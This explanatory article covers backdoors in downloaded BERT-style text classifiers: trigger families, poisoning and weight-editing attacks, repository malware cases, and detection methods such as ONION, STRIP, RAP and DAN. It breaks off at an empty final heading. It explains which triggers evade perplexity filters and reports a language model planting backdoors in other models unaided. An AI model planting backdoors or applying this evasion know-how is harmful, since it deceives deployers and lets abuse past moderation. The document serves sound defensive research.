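# Detecting backdoors in downloaded text classifiers without access to training data

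## What a deployer has to work with, and what a backdoor looks like

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as toxic or acceptable, spam or not spam. Many organisations download a checkpoint, which is the file of trained weights, from a public repository such as Hugging Face instead of training their own classifier. Whoever made the checkpoint may have hidden a backdoor, or trojan, in it, which changes the classifier's behaviour only when the input contains a secret trigger. For example, a backdoor in an online forum's toxicity filter would let through any abusive comment that contains a word chosen by the attacker, while the filter treats all other comments as usual. The label the attacker wants, here "acceptable", is called the target label.

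Research on the problem started with images. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, dates the first attacks to 2017. One of them, BadNets, made an image classifier misread a stop sign when a simple visual mark appeared on it. Early attacks on text models came from Dai and colleagues in 2019 and Kurita and colleagues in 2020. In 2019, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoors. It started the programme in 2020 and ran the first round on text classifiers in March 2021.

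### From a sentence to a label

Most of the classifiers in this research are built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or on close relatives of it. A developer fine-tunes the pretrained model, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task, here comments that people have marked as toxic or acceptable.

The finished classifier's tokenizer splits a comment into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The embedding layer replaces each token with a vector (768 numbers in the base version of BERT), so a comment of *n* tokens becomes a matrix with *n* rows. The matrix then passes through the transformer layers, of which BERT base has twelve. Each layer updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of all the tokens' vectors, and the weights are called attention weights. After the last layer, a small final component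 produces one score per class, called a logit. The class with the highest logit is the label, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Suppose a comment gets a logit of 2 for toxic and −1 for acceptable. Softmax gives toxic a probability of about 95%. If adding one odd word changes the logits to −3 and 4, the probability of acceptable rises to 99.9%. Someone with access only to the outputs would see only that change in probability.

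Anyone with the checkpoint can also inspect the attention weights and compute the gradient of a logit with respect to the embeddings, which measures how much a small change in each token's vector would move the score. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) presents a defence based on these two quantities, because a trigger word tends to dominate both.

### How a backdoor gets in

In the research literature, attackers usually insert a backdoor by poisoning the training data. An attacker with 10,000 training comments might insert a rare word into 100 of the abusive ones and relabel those as acceptable, a poison rate of 1%. Ordinary training then produces a model that flags abusive comments unless they contain the rare word. In the "clean-label" variant, the attacker leaves the labels correct so that the data look normal to anyone who checks them.

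*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) sorts attackers by what they release: a poisoned dataset, a general pretrained model for others to fine-tune, or a finished classifier. An attacker who releases a finished classifier has the most control, because they choose the data, run the training, and can discard any attempt that turns out badly.

An attacker can also skip training and edit the weights directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, describes one such method, BadEdit, which needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts and often reached success rates near 100%. Such attacks have since become much cheaper. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), an inexpensive language model planted backdoors in other, small language models without human help, taking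 16.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card and costing $1.74. Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks changed by 0.07 percentage points.

The remaining way to insert a backdoor is to alter the architecture, for instance by swapping in a malicious activation function. TrojAI's organisers left this method out of their tests. Most classifiers follow a well-known published design, so a deployer can compare the network's definition with the original and ask about any differences.

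Testing the filter on ordinary comments will not expose a backdoor in the weights, because if the trigger is absent from the test set, the test measures only the behaviour that the attacker took care to preserve. Cui and colleagues' summary of textual attacks puts their success rate close to 100%, with little loss of accuracy on clean text. The deployer can't try every possible trigger either, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens already yields 900 million ordered pairs. Poor accuracy is weak evidence of a backdoor, because a model that keeps getting one category wrong may just be a bad model. TrojAI had trouble telling the two apart throughout. Some clean models also have natural triggers, which are words that flip their answers although nobody planted them.

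### Four families of trigger

The table shows one invented comment under each kind of trigger that recurs in the literature.

| Trigger | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|
| None | You are an idiot and nobody here wants to read your posts. |
| Rare word ("cf") | You are an idiot cf and nobody here wants to read your posts. |
| Phrase ("as my aunt used to say") | You are an idiot and, as my aunt used to say, nobody here wants to read your posts. |
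| Sentence structure (an opening "if" clause) | If you ever wondered, nobody here wants to read the posts of an idiot like you. |
| Style (biblical English) | Thou art a fool, and none that dwell here desire to read thy writings. |

The rare word and the phrase are static triggers, since the same string goes into every text. Sentence structure and style are dynamic triggers, because they are properties of the whole text and the wording differs each time. Detection methods that search for a particular string can't find the triggers in the last two rows.

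Experimenters favour triggers like "cf", "mb" and "tq" because these strings almost never occur in normal writing, so the backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy on clean text or activate by accident. But a person reading the text may well notice them. Common phrases are harder to spot, but Reese and colleagues point out that innocent users will sometimes type them too. Some attackers therefore require a combination of words to activate the backdoor.

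A drawback of dynamic triggers is that the attacker has to rewrite the message, which can change its meaning. Cui and colleagues scored how much of the original meaning survived in poisoned film-review sentences, out of 100. Inserting rare words scored 93, adding a sentence 84, changing the sentence structure 66 and changing the style 59. When the score is low, it is hard to tell whether the label flipped because of the backdoor or because the sentence's meaning changed, and Cui and colleagues think earlier work overstated the attacks' effectiveness for this reason. TrojAI's text rounds used only words and short phrases as triggers, so their results apply to static triggers.

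### Has anyone found one in public?

There appears to be no confirmed case of a public text classifier with a malicious backdoor in its weights. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were not yet turning up in the wild. TrojAI's researchers had tried their detection methods on models from public repositories and identified no coordinated attack.

In the documented attacks through model repositories, attackers used ordinary malware or tampered with the files around the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a model consists of weights and code, and that malware scanners deal with the code. In May 2026 a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that detects and redacts personal data in text (The Hacker News, 2026), reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging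 Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though the company considers that figure almost certainly inflated. The harm came from a loader script that fetched password-stealing software.

A case from November 2026 comes closer. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. In some of these, a trigger phrase in the user's message switched on hidden instructions. The phrase was in the chat template, a small program that formats the conversation before it reaches the model, and the weights were not involved. According to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026), Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November,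 but a copy of one file remained available on Ollama, another distribution site.

It is debatable how reassuring the missing case is, because Düzgün's scan covered templates and hidden bytes and would have missed a backdoor in the weights. Few deployers look for one either. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) observes that a downloaded model can go into service without any check on the behaviour of its weights, and that signatures and provenance records do not provide one. A valid signature establishes who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, so a backdoored file will still have a valid signature if the attacker is the publisher who signed it. Microsoft security researchers now treat the risk as practical. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's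 code.

### What the deployer has

The deployer has the checkpoint, so they can run it, read every weight and compute gradients. They also have a clean sample, a small set of trusted, trigger-free texts that they collected themselves. They do not have the training data, and they do not know whether the model has a backdoor or, if it does, what the trigger and target label are. Abad and colleagues class this partial access as "grey-box" and call the clean sample a standard assumption in the literature. The assumption is mild for a forum, since moderators can read and label a few hundred old comments.

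Reference models are a much more demanding requirement. These are models known to be clean or backdoored, used to train or calibrate a detector. TrojAI supplied them to its contestants, but an ordinary deployer would have to build them, including the backdoored ones. Das and colleagues assume that the defender lacks even one trusted clean model. An intermediate case is a checkpoint fine-tuned from a well-known public model, because the deployer can also download the original and compare the two. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) relies on such a trusted base model.

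With these materials, the deployer can check the model for a backdoor before deployment, or check each input for a trigger at run time. Abad and colleagues call these offline and online defences. An offline defence has time for a long computation, but no trigger to examine unless it finds one itself. An online defence can examine the triggered inputs the attacker sends, but it has to finish within the time it takes to handle a comment, and the attack is already under way by the time such an input arrives.

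| Test | What it needs from the downloaded model | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filtering: find words that a separate language model rates as surprising | Nothing | Does this input carry a trigger? |
| Input perturbation: alter the text and watch the prediction | Outputs only, in the basic form | Does this input carry a trigger? |
| Trigger inversion: search for a change that pushes many texts to one label | Usually the weights, for gradients | Is this model backdoored? |
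| Meta-classifier: a classifier that judges other models | Weights, or outputs on chosen texts | Is this model backdoored? |

A customer who reaches a classifier only through a company's online interface can still use the tests that need nothing more than outputs.

### Scoring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target label. If the forum's filter passes 190 of 200 abusive comments that contain the trigger, the ASR is 95%. Some of the same comments may also pass without the trigger. If 20 do, the trigger increases the number passed by 170.

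The false positive rate is the share of clean items that a detector flags, and its consequences differ between the two questions. A detector that flags 2 of 40 clean models has a rate of 5%, and each mistake leads the deployer to discard or investigate a good model. On a forum that receives 100,000 clean comments a day, an input filter with the same rate would hold up 5,000 of them.

Most detectors return a score, and the false positive rate depends on where the user sets the cut-off. Say a detector gives three backdoored models probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. A cut-off of 0.5 catches two of the three backdoored models and wrongly flags one of the three clean ones. ROC-AUC needs no cut-off, because it measures the probability that a random backdoored model scores above a random clean one. Here the backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine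 possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the ROC-AUC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Cross-entropy depends on the probabilities themselves. It is the average, over all models, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. For these six models it is 0.48, where lower is better and a detector that always answers 0.5 gets 0.69. Confident errors raise it sharply. A clean model with a score of 0.99 adds 4.6 to the sum, and one with a score of exactly 1 makes it infinite. Dividing all six scores by ten doesn't change the ranking, so the ROC-AUC stays at 0.89, but the cross-entropy rises to 1.40.

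TrojAI first ranked its contestants by cross-entropy. Reese and colleagues report that the teams spent considerable time calibrating their probabilities and learned to clip extreme ones to avoid the penalty for confident errors, and that the programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure. ROC-AUC suits a contest over many models, but it does not supply the cut-off that a deployer needs to judge a single checkpoint.

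## Filtering out words that surprise a language model

Perplexity filters can detect rare-word triggers because a language model gives a very low probability to a string like "cf" that is out of place in the middle of a comment. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) deletes such out-of-place words and passes the remaining text to the classifier. Papers on text backdoors were still using this defence as a standard comparison in 2026.

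### Scoring each word

A language model such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, gives each token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity condenses these probabilities into one number. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln P(token | earlier tokens)),

where the sum runs over all *N* tokens. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Fluent text has a low perplexity and scrambled text a high one.

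ONION first computes the perplexity *p*₀ of the whole text. It then deletes the first word, computes the perplexity *p*₁ of the remainder, puts the word back, and does the same for every other word. The suspicion score of word *i* is

*f*ᵢ = *p*₀ − *p*ᵢ.

A large positive score means the text became much less surprising without the word. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold, and the classifier labels the remaining text.

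Qi and colleagues use the sentence "I really love cf this 3D movie" to illustrate the problem. The perplexities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic, and the full sentence has *p*₀ = 900.

| Deleted word | Perplexity of the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | 980 | −80 |
| really | 940 | −40 |
| love | 1,010 | −110 |
| cf | 140 | 760 |
| this | 930 | −30 |
| 3D | 820 | 80 |
| movie | 1,050 | −150 |

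With a threshold of 100, ONION deletes only "cf", and the classifier receives "I really love this 3D movie". With a threshold of 50, it would also delete "3D". Most ordinary words score below zero because removing them makes the sentence more surprising to the language model.

A text of *n* words needs *n* + 1 perplexity computations. A forum that receives 100,000 comments a day, averaging 25 words each, would run the language model 2.6 million times a day and the classifier 100,000 times. The runs are independent, so a graphics card can process many at once, but long texts still take a lot of computation. Emails in LingSpam, a spam dataset that Cui and colleagues use, average 695 words.

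Triggers are also harder to detect in long texts, because perplexity averages over all the tokens. Suppose one token's negative log probability is 12 above the average of the others. It raises the perplexity of a 20-token text by about 82%, but that of a 695-token text by less than 2%. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), which tested ONION on models that write hardware-design code, also found triggers easier to detect in short prompts.

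Qi and colleagues tried two search algorithms that look for the best combination of words to delete. Against a rare-word backdoor in a BERT film-review classifier, one of them, a genetic algorithm, cut the attack success rate by 82 percentage points, while ONION cut it by 62. But the genetic algorithm lowered clean accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 0.9 for ONION, and both searches took much longer than ONION.

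### Setting the threshold

The threshold is ONION's only adjustable setting. Qi and colleagues set it as low as they could without reducing accuracy on clean validation texts. A deployer with a labelled clean sample can do the same by running the filter at several thresholds and choosing the lowest one that doesn't reduce accuracy.

Another method, which needs no labels, is to set the threshold so that about 5% of clean texts contain a word above it, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) sets the threshold to zero for unfamiliar datasets, which removes every word whose deletion makes the text any less surprising, including "3D" in the table above.

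The right threshold depends on what the deployer does with a suspicious text. The original ONION deletes suspicious words and classifies what remains, and a classifier can often still label a text correctly without one harmless word. Many later papers use the same scores to flag the whole text for rejection or review. A forum that flags comments this way needs a threshold that is much harder to trigger, because each false alarm delays somebody's post.

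### How well it removes inserted triggers

Qi and colleagues tested five attacks. Three are versions of BadNets adapted to text: one inserts rare words, one medium-frequency words and one common words. RIPPLES also inserts rare words, but it adjusts their embeddings and targets pretrained models that somebody will fine-tune later. InSent inserts a fixed sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie".

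The researchers tested ONION on two backdoored models, BERT and a BiLSTM, an older type of neural network that processes text in sequence. They tested BERT both straight after the poisoned training and after further fine-tuning on clean data. The datasets were film reviews (SST-2), tweets labelled as offensive or not (OffensEval) and news items sorted by topic (AG News). On average, ONION lowered the ASR by 56 points and clean accuracy by 0.99 points.

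The next table gives the ASR for BERT immediately after the poisoned training, which is the case where a deployer runs a downloaded checkpoint unchanged.

| Trigger | Film reviews | Tweets | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% → 38% | 100% → 53% | 100% → 52% |
| Medium-frequency words | 100% → 33% | 100% → 23% | 100% → 13% |
| Common words | 93% → 39% | 99% → 23% | 100% → 13% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% → 76% | 100% → 59% | 100% → 37% |

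These are large drops, but any of the remaining rates would be enough for an attacker who can post repeatedly. Qi and colleagues break down the remaining 38% for rare-word triggers in film reviews. ONION deleted the trigger from 690 of the 912 poisoned reviews. It missed the trigger in the other 222, and all 222 received the target label. So did 18% of the 690 reviews whose trigger was deleted, though some of those are ordinary mistakes that the classifier would also make on the original text.

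Rare words survived better than common ones in tweets and news, which is odd because a rare word should stand out more. This may be because the attackers put three trigger words into each tweet and five into each news item, and one surviving rare word may be enough to activate the backdoor. In the film reviews, which had only one trigger word each, the difference almost disappears.

### Names, slang and typing errors

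Ordinary writing contains many improbable words, so ONION can delete harmless ones. In the film-review test, it deleted at least one word from 29% of the clean sentences, and most of the words it wrongly deleted were rare. In one poisoned review about an actor's jump from the "little screen to big", it deleted both the trigger "mn" and the word "screen".

A breakdown of the results by Qi and colleagues gives some reason to doubt their conclusion that such deletions have little effect on accuracy. The classifier correctly labeled about 90% of the clean sentences that lost no words and about 82% of the 524 that lost at least one. (The counts in the breakdown imply an overall accuracy of 87.8%, while the main results give 89.95%.) Sentences with unusual words may be harder to classify even when nothing is deleted, so the deletions may not explain the whole gap. When Cui and colleagues ran ONION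 on the same film-review dataset, it reduced a clean BERT classifier's accuracy from 91.1% to 86.8%, a much larger loss than Qi and colleagues found.

ONION can also weaken a toxicity filter by deleting the words that make a comment abusive, since a misspelt insult is an improbable word. A deployer can check for this by listing the words that ONION removes from abusive comments in the clean sample. The tweet results are mildly reassuring, because ONION lowered a clean BERT classifier's accuracy by only 0.7 points.

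Flagging whole comments works less well. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, tested ONION on classifiers built from the language model Qwen2.5-7B. On Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, the backdoor made the classifier call comments toxic. With the cut-off set to flag 5% of clean comments, 68% of the comments with a rare-word trigger still got past the filter and received the target label. On TREC, a dataset of short questions, only 6% of the questions with the trigger did.

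An experiment on text generators helps to explain such misses. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used ONION to screen prompts for models that generate text by filling in many masked words at once. In a test with a backdoor that inserted malicious code, the trigger was ONION's top-scoring word in 84% of the triggered prompts. Yet ONION flagged only 29% of those prompts at a false positive rate of 5%, because the clean prompts contained words that were just as strange.

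### Triggers that read like normal text

ONION assumes that a trigger is an out-of-place word. Cui and colleagues tested ONION on BERT film-review classifiers with four kinds of trigger, and separately measured how each trigger changed the reviews' perplexity. The table's last column gives the share of triggered reviews that received the target label from a model trained without poisoned examples.

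| Trigger | Change in perplexity | ASR, no filter | ASR with ONION | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | +413 | 100% | 20.5% | 12.3% |
| Added sentence | −142 | 100% | 95.5% | 15.4% |
| Sentence structure | −167 | 86.1% | 92.7% | 32.5% |
| Style | +228 | 77.3% | 82.6% | 29.0% |

ONION brought the success rate of the rare-word attack close to that of a clean model but had almost no effect on the added-sentence attack. A fluent sentence lowers the average surprise of the text, and deleting one word from "I watch this 3D movie" makes the sentence less fluent, so the trigger's words tend to score below zero. Even when ONION deletes one or two of them, the others can still activate the backdoor.

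Changing the sentence structure also lowers perplexity, and it leaves no out-of-place word to delete. Biblical or poetic style raises perplexity, but the increase is spread over the whole sentence, so deleting any one word removes little of it. For both dynamic triggers, the ASR was slightly higher with the filter than without it. The deletions probably damaged the text enough to cause more mistakes, since clean accuracy in these two models fell by six to seven points.

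The result for the added sentence is much worse than the 76% that Qi and colleagues reported for the same dataset and type of model. Differences in the threshold or the trigger sentence could explain the gap.

Lowering the threshold doesn't make the method work. *TrapVLA* (2026) reports a test of ONION on 148 written robot instructions with fluent triggers and 37 clean ones. At a threshold of zero, ONION deleted part of the trigger in four of the 148. At −5 it did so in 57% of them, but it also altered 95% of the clean instructions. ONION didn't remove a whole trigger at any threshold.

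### Results with newer models

GPT-2 is old, and the scoring model can be replaced without changing the rest of the method. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) reports results for ONION with two stronger models, Mistral and LLaMA-3.1. With these models, ONION flagged between 78.5% and 83% of texts with a word trigger and 1.5% to 3% of clean texts. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 and caught 51% to 52% of classifier inputs with two inserted adverbs, while flagging 5% to 6% of clean ones. The triggers and texts differed, so the better scoring model may not explain all of the improvement.

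The stronger models still flagged only 8% to 10% of texts with a trigger sentence and 0% to 11% of texts with a style trigger. Using a better language model helps little here because it assigns high probability to fluent text. Under LLaMA-3.1, instructions rewritten in one of the trigger styles had a lower perplexity than the clean instructions (10.75 versus 19.12).

The same pattern holds when the classifier is a larger language model. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned four models of seven billion parameters to sort news items and questions, and ran ONION on their inputs. The table shows the remaining ASR across the models.

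| Trigger | News | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two inserted adverbs | 26–50% | 2–50% |
| Fixed phrase ("Current year: 2024") | 100% | 98–100% |
| Sentence structure | not tested | 98–100% |
| Emotional style | 98–100% | 100% |

ONION missed the fixed phrase, a static trigger, as often as it missed the dynamic triggers. At the threshold that flagged 5% to 6% of clean texts, it flagged 5% to 6% of the texts with the phrase, which is no better than chance. The filter's success depends on whether the trigger reads naturally, and an attacker can choose a natural phrase as easily as a rare word. Liu and Zou found the same for sentences inserted into the inputs of their Qwen classifiers. With 5% of clean texts flagged, between 73% and almost 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the dataset.

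Instead of deleting one word at a time, as ONION does, a filter can reject any text whose total perplexity is too high, or it can use the downloaded model itself to calculate how likely each word is. Wang and colleagues compared both methods with ONION across twelve groups of tests on their text generators, at a false positive rate of 5%. On average, whole-text perplexity under GPT-2 caught about 22% of triggered prompts, ONION about 37%, and the downloaded model's own word probabilities 55%. An ordinary BERT classifier can't supply those probabilities directly, because fine-tuning for classification replaces the component that predicts words.

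Wang and colleagues did far better with UNMASK, which combines two measurements. It hides each word of the prompt in turn and records how poorly the surrounding words predict it and how much the model's answer changes without it. An unusual name scores low if removing it doesn't change the answer, as does an important word that fits its context. UNMASK caught 99.3% of triggered prompts at the same false positive rate, but it needs a model that can predict a hidden word at any position.

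## Perturbing an input and watching the prediction

A fluent trigger can pass a perplexity filter, but it still has to control the classifier's prediction. The attacker wants it to work in any text, so the poisoned training makes the model follow the trigger and ignore the words around it. In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) planted the trigger "cf" in a BERT classifier of Amazon reviews, with positive as the target label. When they gave the model texts made of 200 random words plus the trigger, it labelled 99.6% of them positive.

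A backdoored classifier's prediction depends much more on a comment's overall wording when the comment is clean than when it contains the trigger. If someone replaces half the words in a clean comment, the classifier usually becomes less certain or changes its answer. Perturbation tests alter an input in this way and flag it if the prediction is unusually stable. Related tests look for the trigger's influence in the model's internal values. All these tests are online defences.

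### Replacing words at random

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, developed the idea for image classifiers. Their test missed fewer than 1% of triggered images while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) extended it to text and audio in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*. The text version treats each incoming text as follows:

1. Make *N* copies of the text.
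2. For each copy, draw a random text from the clean sample and rank its words by TF-IDF, a score that favours words that are frequent in that text but rare in others.
3. Replace a fixed share of the copy's words, chosen at random, with the top-ranked words.
4. Run the classifier on every copy and average the entropy of the *N* predictions.
5. Flag the original text if the average is below a threshold.

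Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If *y*ₙᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to class *i* for copy *n*, the average is

*H* = −(1/*N*) × Σₙ Σᵢ *y*ₙᵢ log₂ *y*ₙᵢ.

With two classes, the entropy of a prediction ranges from 0, when the classifier is certain, to 1, when it gives each class a probability of 50%. The invented example below uses four copies of each comment and gives the probability of "acceptable" for each copy.

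| Original comment | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| With trigger | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The entropy threshold is set using the clean sample. With 200 clean texts and a false positive rate of 5%, it is the tenth-lowest entropy. At a rate of 1%, the threshold would depend on only the two lowest values, so a small sample gives an unreliable threshold.

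Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on two older types of neural network, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN). They put seven trigger words into 100-word film reviews and ten into 150-word consumer complaints, then made 100 copies of each text and replaced 70% of the words in each copy. The table gives the share of triggered texts that STRIP missed.

| False positive rate | Film reviews (LSTM) | Complaints (LSTM) | Complaints (CNN) |
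|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 0.05% |
| 3% | 2.1% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 7.1% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| 0.5% | 19.9% | 36.9% | 13.1% |

For the film reviews, which have only two classes, the researchers took replacement words from texts in the class opposite to the prediction. When they drew from both classes, the share of triggered inputs that STRIP missed rose from 2.1% to 10.3%, at a false positive rate of 3%. The same choice would matter on a forum, because an acceptable comment tends to stay acceptable when its new words come from other acceptable comments.

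The misses rise steeply at low false positive rates because the classifier stays confident about some clean texts however many words are changed. A review that praises the film in every sentence is a likely example. A threshold low enough to avoid flagging such texts also misses triggered ones.

The formula adds to the problem because it measures only the classifier's confidence in each copy, not whether the copies get the same label. If the classifier calls half the copies toxic and half acceptable, all with 99% confidence, the average entropy is only 0.08. STRIP would probably flag that text even though the label changes from copy to copy.

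The long triggers also made the task easier. When STRIP replaces 70% of a 100-word review, about 92% of the copies keep at least one word of a seven-word trigger, but only 30% keep a one-word trigger. Copies that lose the trigger are classified like clean text, which raises the average entropy. In Gao and colleagues' own tests with triggers of one to fifteen words, STRIP generally missed fewer texts as the trigger grew longer.

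Replacing fewer words makes a short trigger more likely to survive, but it also leaves the predictions for clean texts too stable. Yang and colleagues tried replacing from 5% to 90% of the words in tests on BERT classifiers, with one trigger word or sentence per text. The best share was 5% for tweets, 40% for rare words in long film reviews and 70% for rare words in Jigsaw comments. They reported STRIP's results at the best share for each attack, which a deployer can't find without knowing the trigger. Reese and colleagues similarly found that DUBIOUS, a TrojAI method that compares an input's output statistics with those of altered clean samples, detects triggered inputs more accurately when the defender assumes a particular kind of trigger.

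### Adding one specially tuned word

RAP, Yang and colleagues' own method, replaces the many random edits with one edit the defender prepares in advance. The defender first chooses to protect the label an attacker would most likely want, which for the forum's filter is "acceptable". They then pick a rare word, such as "mb", and adjust its embedding until adding the word to the start of a clean text moderately lowers the classifier's confidence. All other weights stay the same, so predictions on texts without the word don't change.

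Let *d* be the drop in the probability of the protected label when the word is added. The tuning uses clean texts with that label and minimises the average of

max(0, 0.1 − *d*) + max(0, *d* − 0.3).

This quantity is zero when the drop is between 0.1 and 0.3. The lower limit ensures that clean texts react to the word. The upper limit is there because a very disruptive word would also reduce the model's confidence in triggered texts, making them look like clean ones.

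Suppose the classifier gives a clean comment a 96% probability of being acceptable, and adding "mb" lowers that to 78%, a drop of 18 percentage points. An abusive comment with the attacker's trigger might go from 99% to 98%, a drop of 1 point. RAP flags inputs whose drop is below a threshold, again set on the clean sample. If any class could be the target, the defender can tune a word for each class.

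Yang and colleagues compared RAP with STRIP on two toxicity datasets. The table gives the share of triggered texts each method missed when its threshold was set for a 1% false positive rate on clean texts that the classifier assigned to the protected label. The last row covers embedding poisoning, in which the attacker changes only the trigger word's embedding.

| Trigger | Tweets, STRIP | Tweets, RAP | Jigsaw, STRIP | Jigsaw, RAP |
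|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 30% | 0.03% | 83% | 0.08% |
| Rare word | 11% | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Rare word, embedding poisoning | 88% | 0.2% | 69% | 9.7% |

On three datasets of product, business and film reviews, RAP missed at most 1.4% of poisoned inputs, while STRIP missed between 1% and 48%. ONION missed 94% to 100% of fixed trigger sentences across all five datasets, so RAP is a real advance on those triggers.

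*Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) later found that RAP missed 43% of tweets with an embedding-poisoning trigger at a false positive rate of 5%, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported 0.09% for the same kind of attack, dataset, model and false positive rate. The result may depend heavily on how each team planted the backdoor or tuned the word that RAP adds. Chen and colleagues argue that embedding poisoning creates a weaker backdoor, so confidence in a triggered text also drops when the word is added.

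The two teams also disagree about models that the user fine-tunes on clean data before deployment. Yang and colleagues found that RAP missed at most 9% of triggered texts. When Chen and colleagues took models poisoned on Yelp reviews and fine-tuned them on short film reviews, RAP missed 96% to 100% of the texts with word triggers. Both results could be right because the teams fine-tuned on different datasets, but a deployer couldn't know which result applies to their model.

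In tests by Das and colleagues, at least 93% of attack attempts still succeeded with RAP in use in 23 of 27 combinations of model, dataset and attack. I give this comparison less weight because they describe RAP as a form of randomised smoothing, which is a different technique.

### Looking inside the model

Anyone with the checkpoint can also look for the trigger's effect in the model's internal values, without altering the text. Chen and colleagues' method, DAN, uses the vector of a special token that BERT adds to the start of every text. The model's final component computes the label from this vector, so a trigger has to change the vector before it reaches that component.

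For each layer *i* and each class *j*, DAN computes the average vector *c*ᵢⱼ of the clean sample's texts. It then measures how far a new input's vector *f*ᵢ(*x*) is from the nearest class average:

*M*ᵢ(*x*) = minⱼ (*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *c*ᵢⱼ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *c*ᵢⱼ).

Here Σᵢ is the covariance matrix, which records how the clean vectors vary. This measure, the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean texts vary little. For each layer, DAN subtracts the average clean distance from the input's distance and divides by the standard deviation of the clean distances. The input's score is the largest result from any layer. Suppose clean texts have an average distance of 700 in layer 8, with a standard deviation of 100. An input at 1,500 scores 8 in that layer, so its overall score is 8 even if its distances in the other eleven layers are normal.

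Checking every layer matters because different attacks are detectable in different layers. On short film reviews, the distance in the first layer separated texts with a trigger sentence from clean ones no better than chance. The distance in the tenth layer gave a ROC-AUC of 0.999, and in the last layer 0.75. Embedding poisoning was easiest to detect in the early layers. When Chen and colleagues used the last layer alone, they missed an average of 70% of triggered texts across four attacks, compared with 0.8% for the full method.

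DAN needs a labelled clean sample, and probably a larger one than the other tests. Chen and colleagues had 1,000 to 8,000 validation texts. They used 80% to estimate the class averages and covariance, and the rest to standardise the distances. A covariance matrix for BERT's 768-number vectors has no inverse if estimated from fewer than 768 texts. A forum with a few hundred labelled comments would have to use an approximation, which could make the distances less reliable.

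Das and colleagues' method scores each token by its attention and gradient. It averages the attention weights over all layers and heads (the parallel attention calculations within a layer), then adds up the attention that each token receives. The average token receives exactly 1. The method also computes the gradient of the winning logit with respect to each token's embedding and takes the length of that gradient. The token's score is

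(attention received − 1) × (gradient length / average gradient length).

If "cf" receives 4 units of attention and has a gradient three times the average, it scores 9. An ordinary word with 1.2 units and a gradient of 0.8 times the average scores 0.16. A text's score is its highest token score. For BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT, the researchers set the threshold so that 5% of clean texts exceed it. If a text exceeds the threshold, the method inserts or replaces one or two characters in the most suspicious tokens and runs the classifier again.

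With this defence, the attack success rate fell to 0% for BERT in all nine tests and to at most 9% for DistilBERT. These figures measure the whole procedure, and Das and colleagues do not give a separate detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. The zeros are surprisingly low, because BERT mislabelled about 8% of clean short film reviews in these tests, and some mistakes on triggered reviews should produce the target label by accident. The calculation may have excluded these mistakes.

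ALBERT, another relative of BERT, was harder to defend. The researchers lowered the threshold for ALBERT until about 35% of clean texts would exceed it. On short film reviews, 20% of attacks that used word substitutions as triggers still succeeded, and clean accuracy was 82%, compared with 92% under ONION. The clean texts used to set the threshold came from a 20% share of the original training data, which a deployer wouldn't have. Like ONION, the method may alter the insult that makes a comment abusive.

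### Using only the labels

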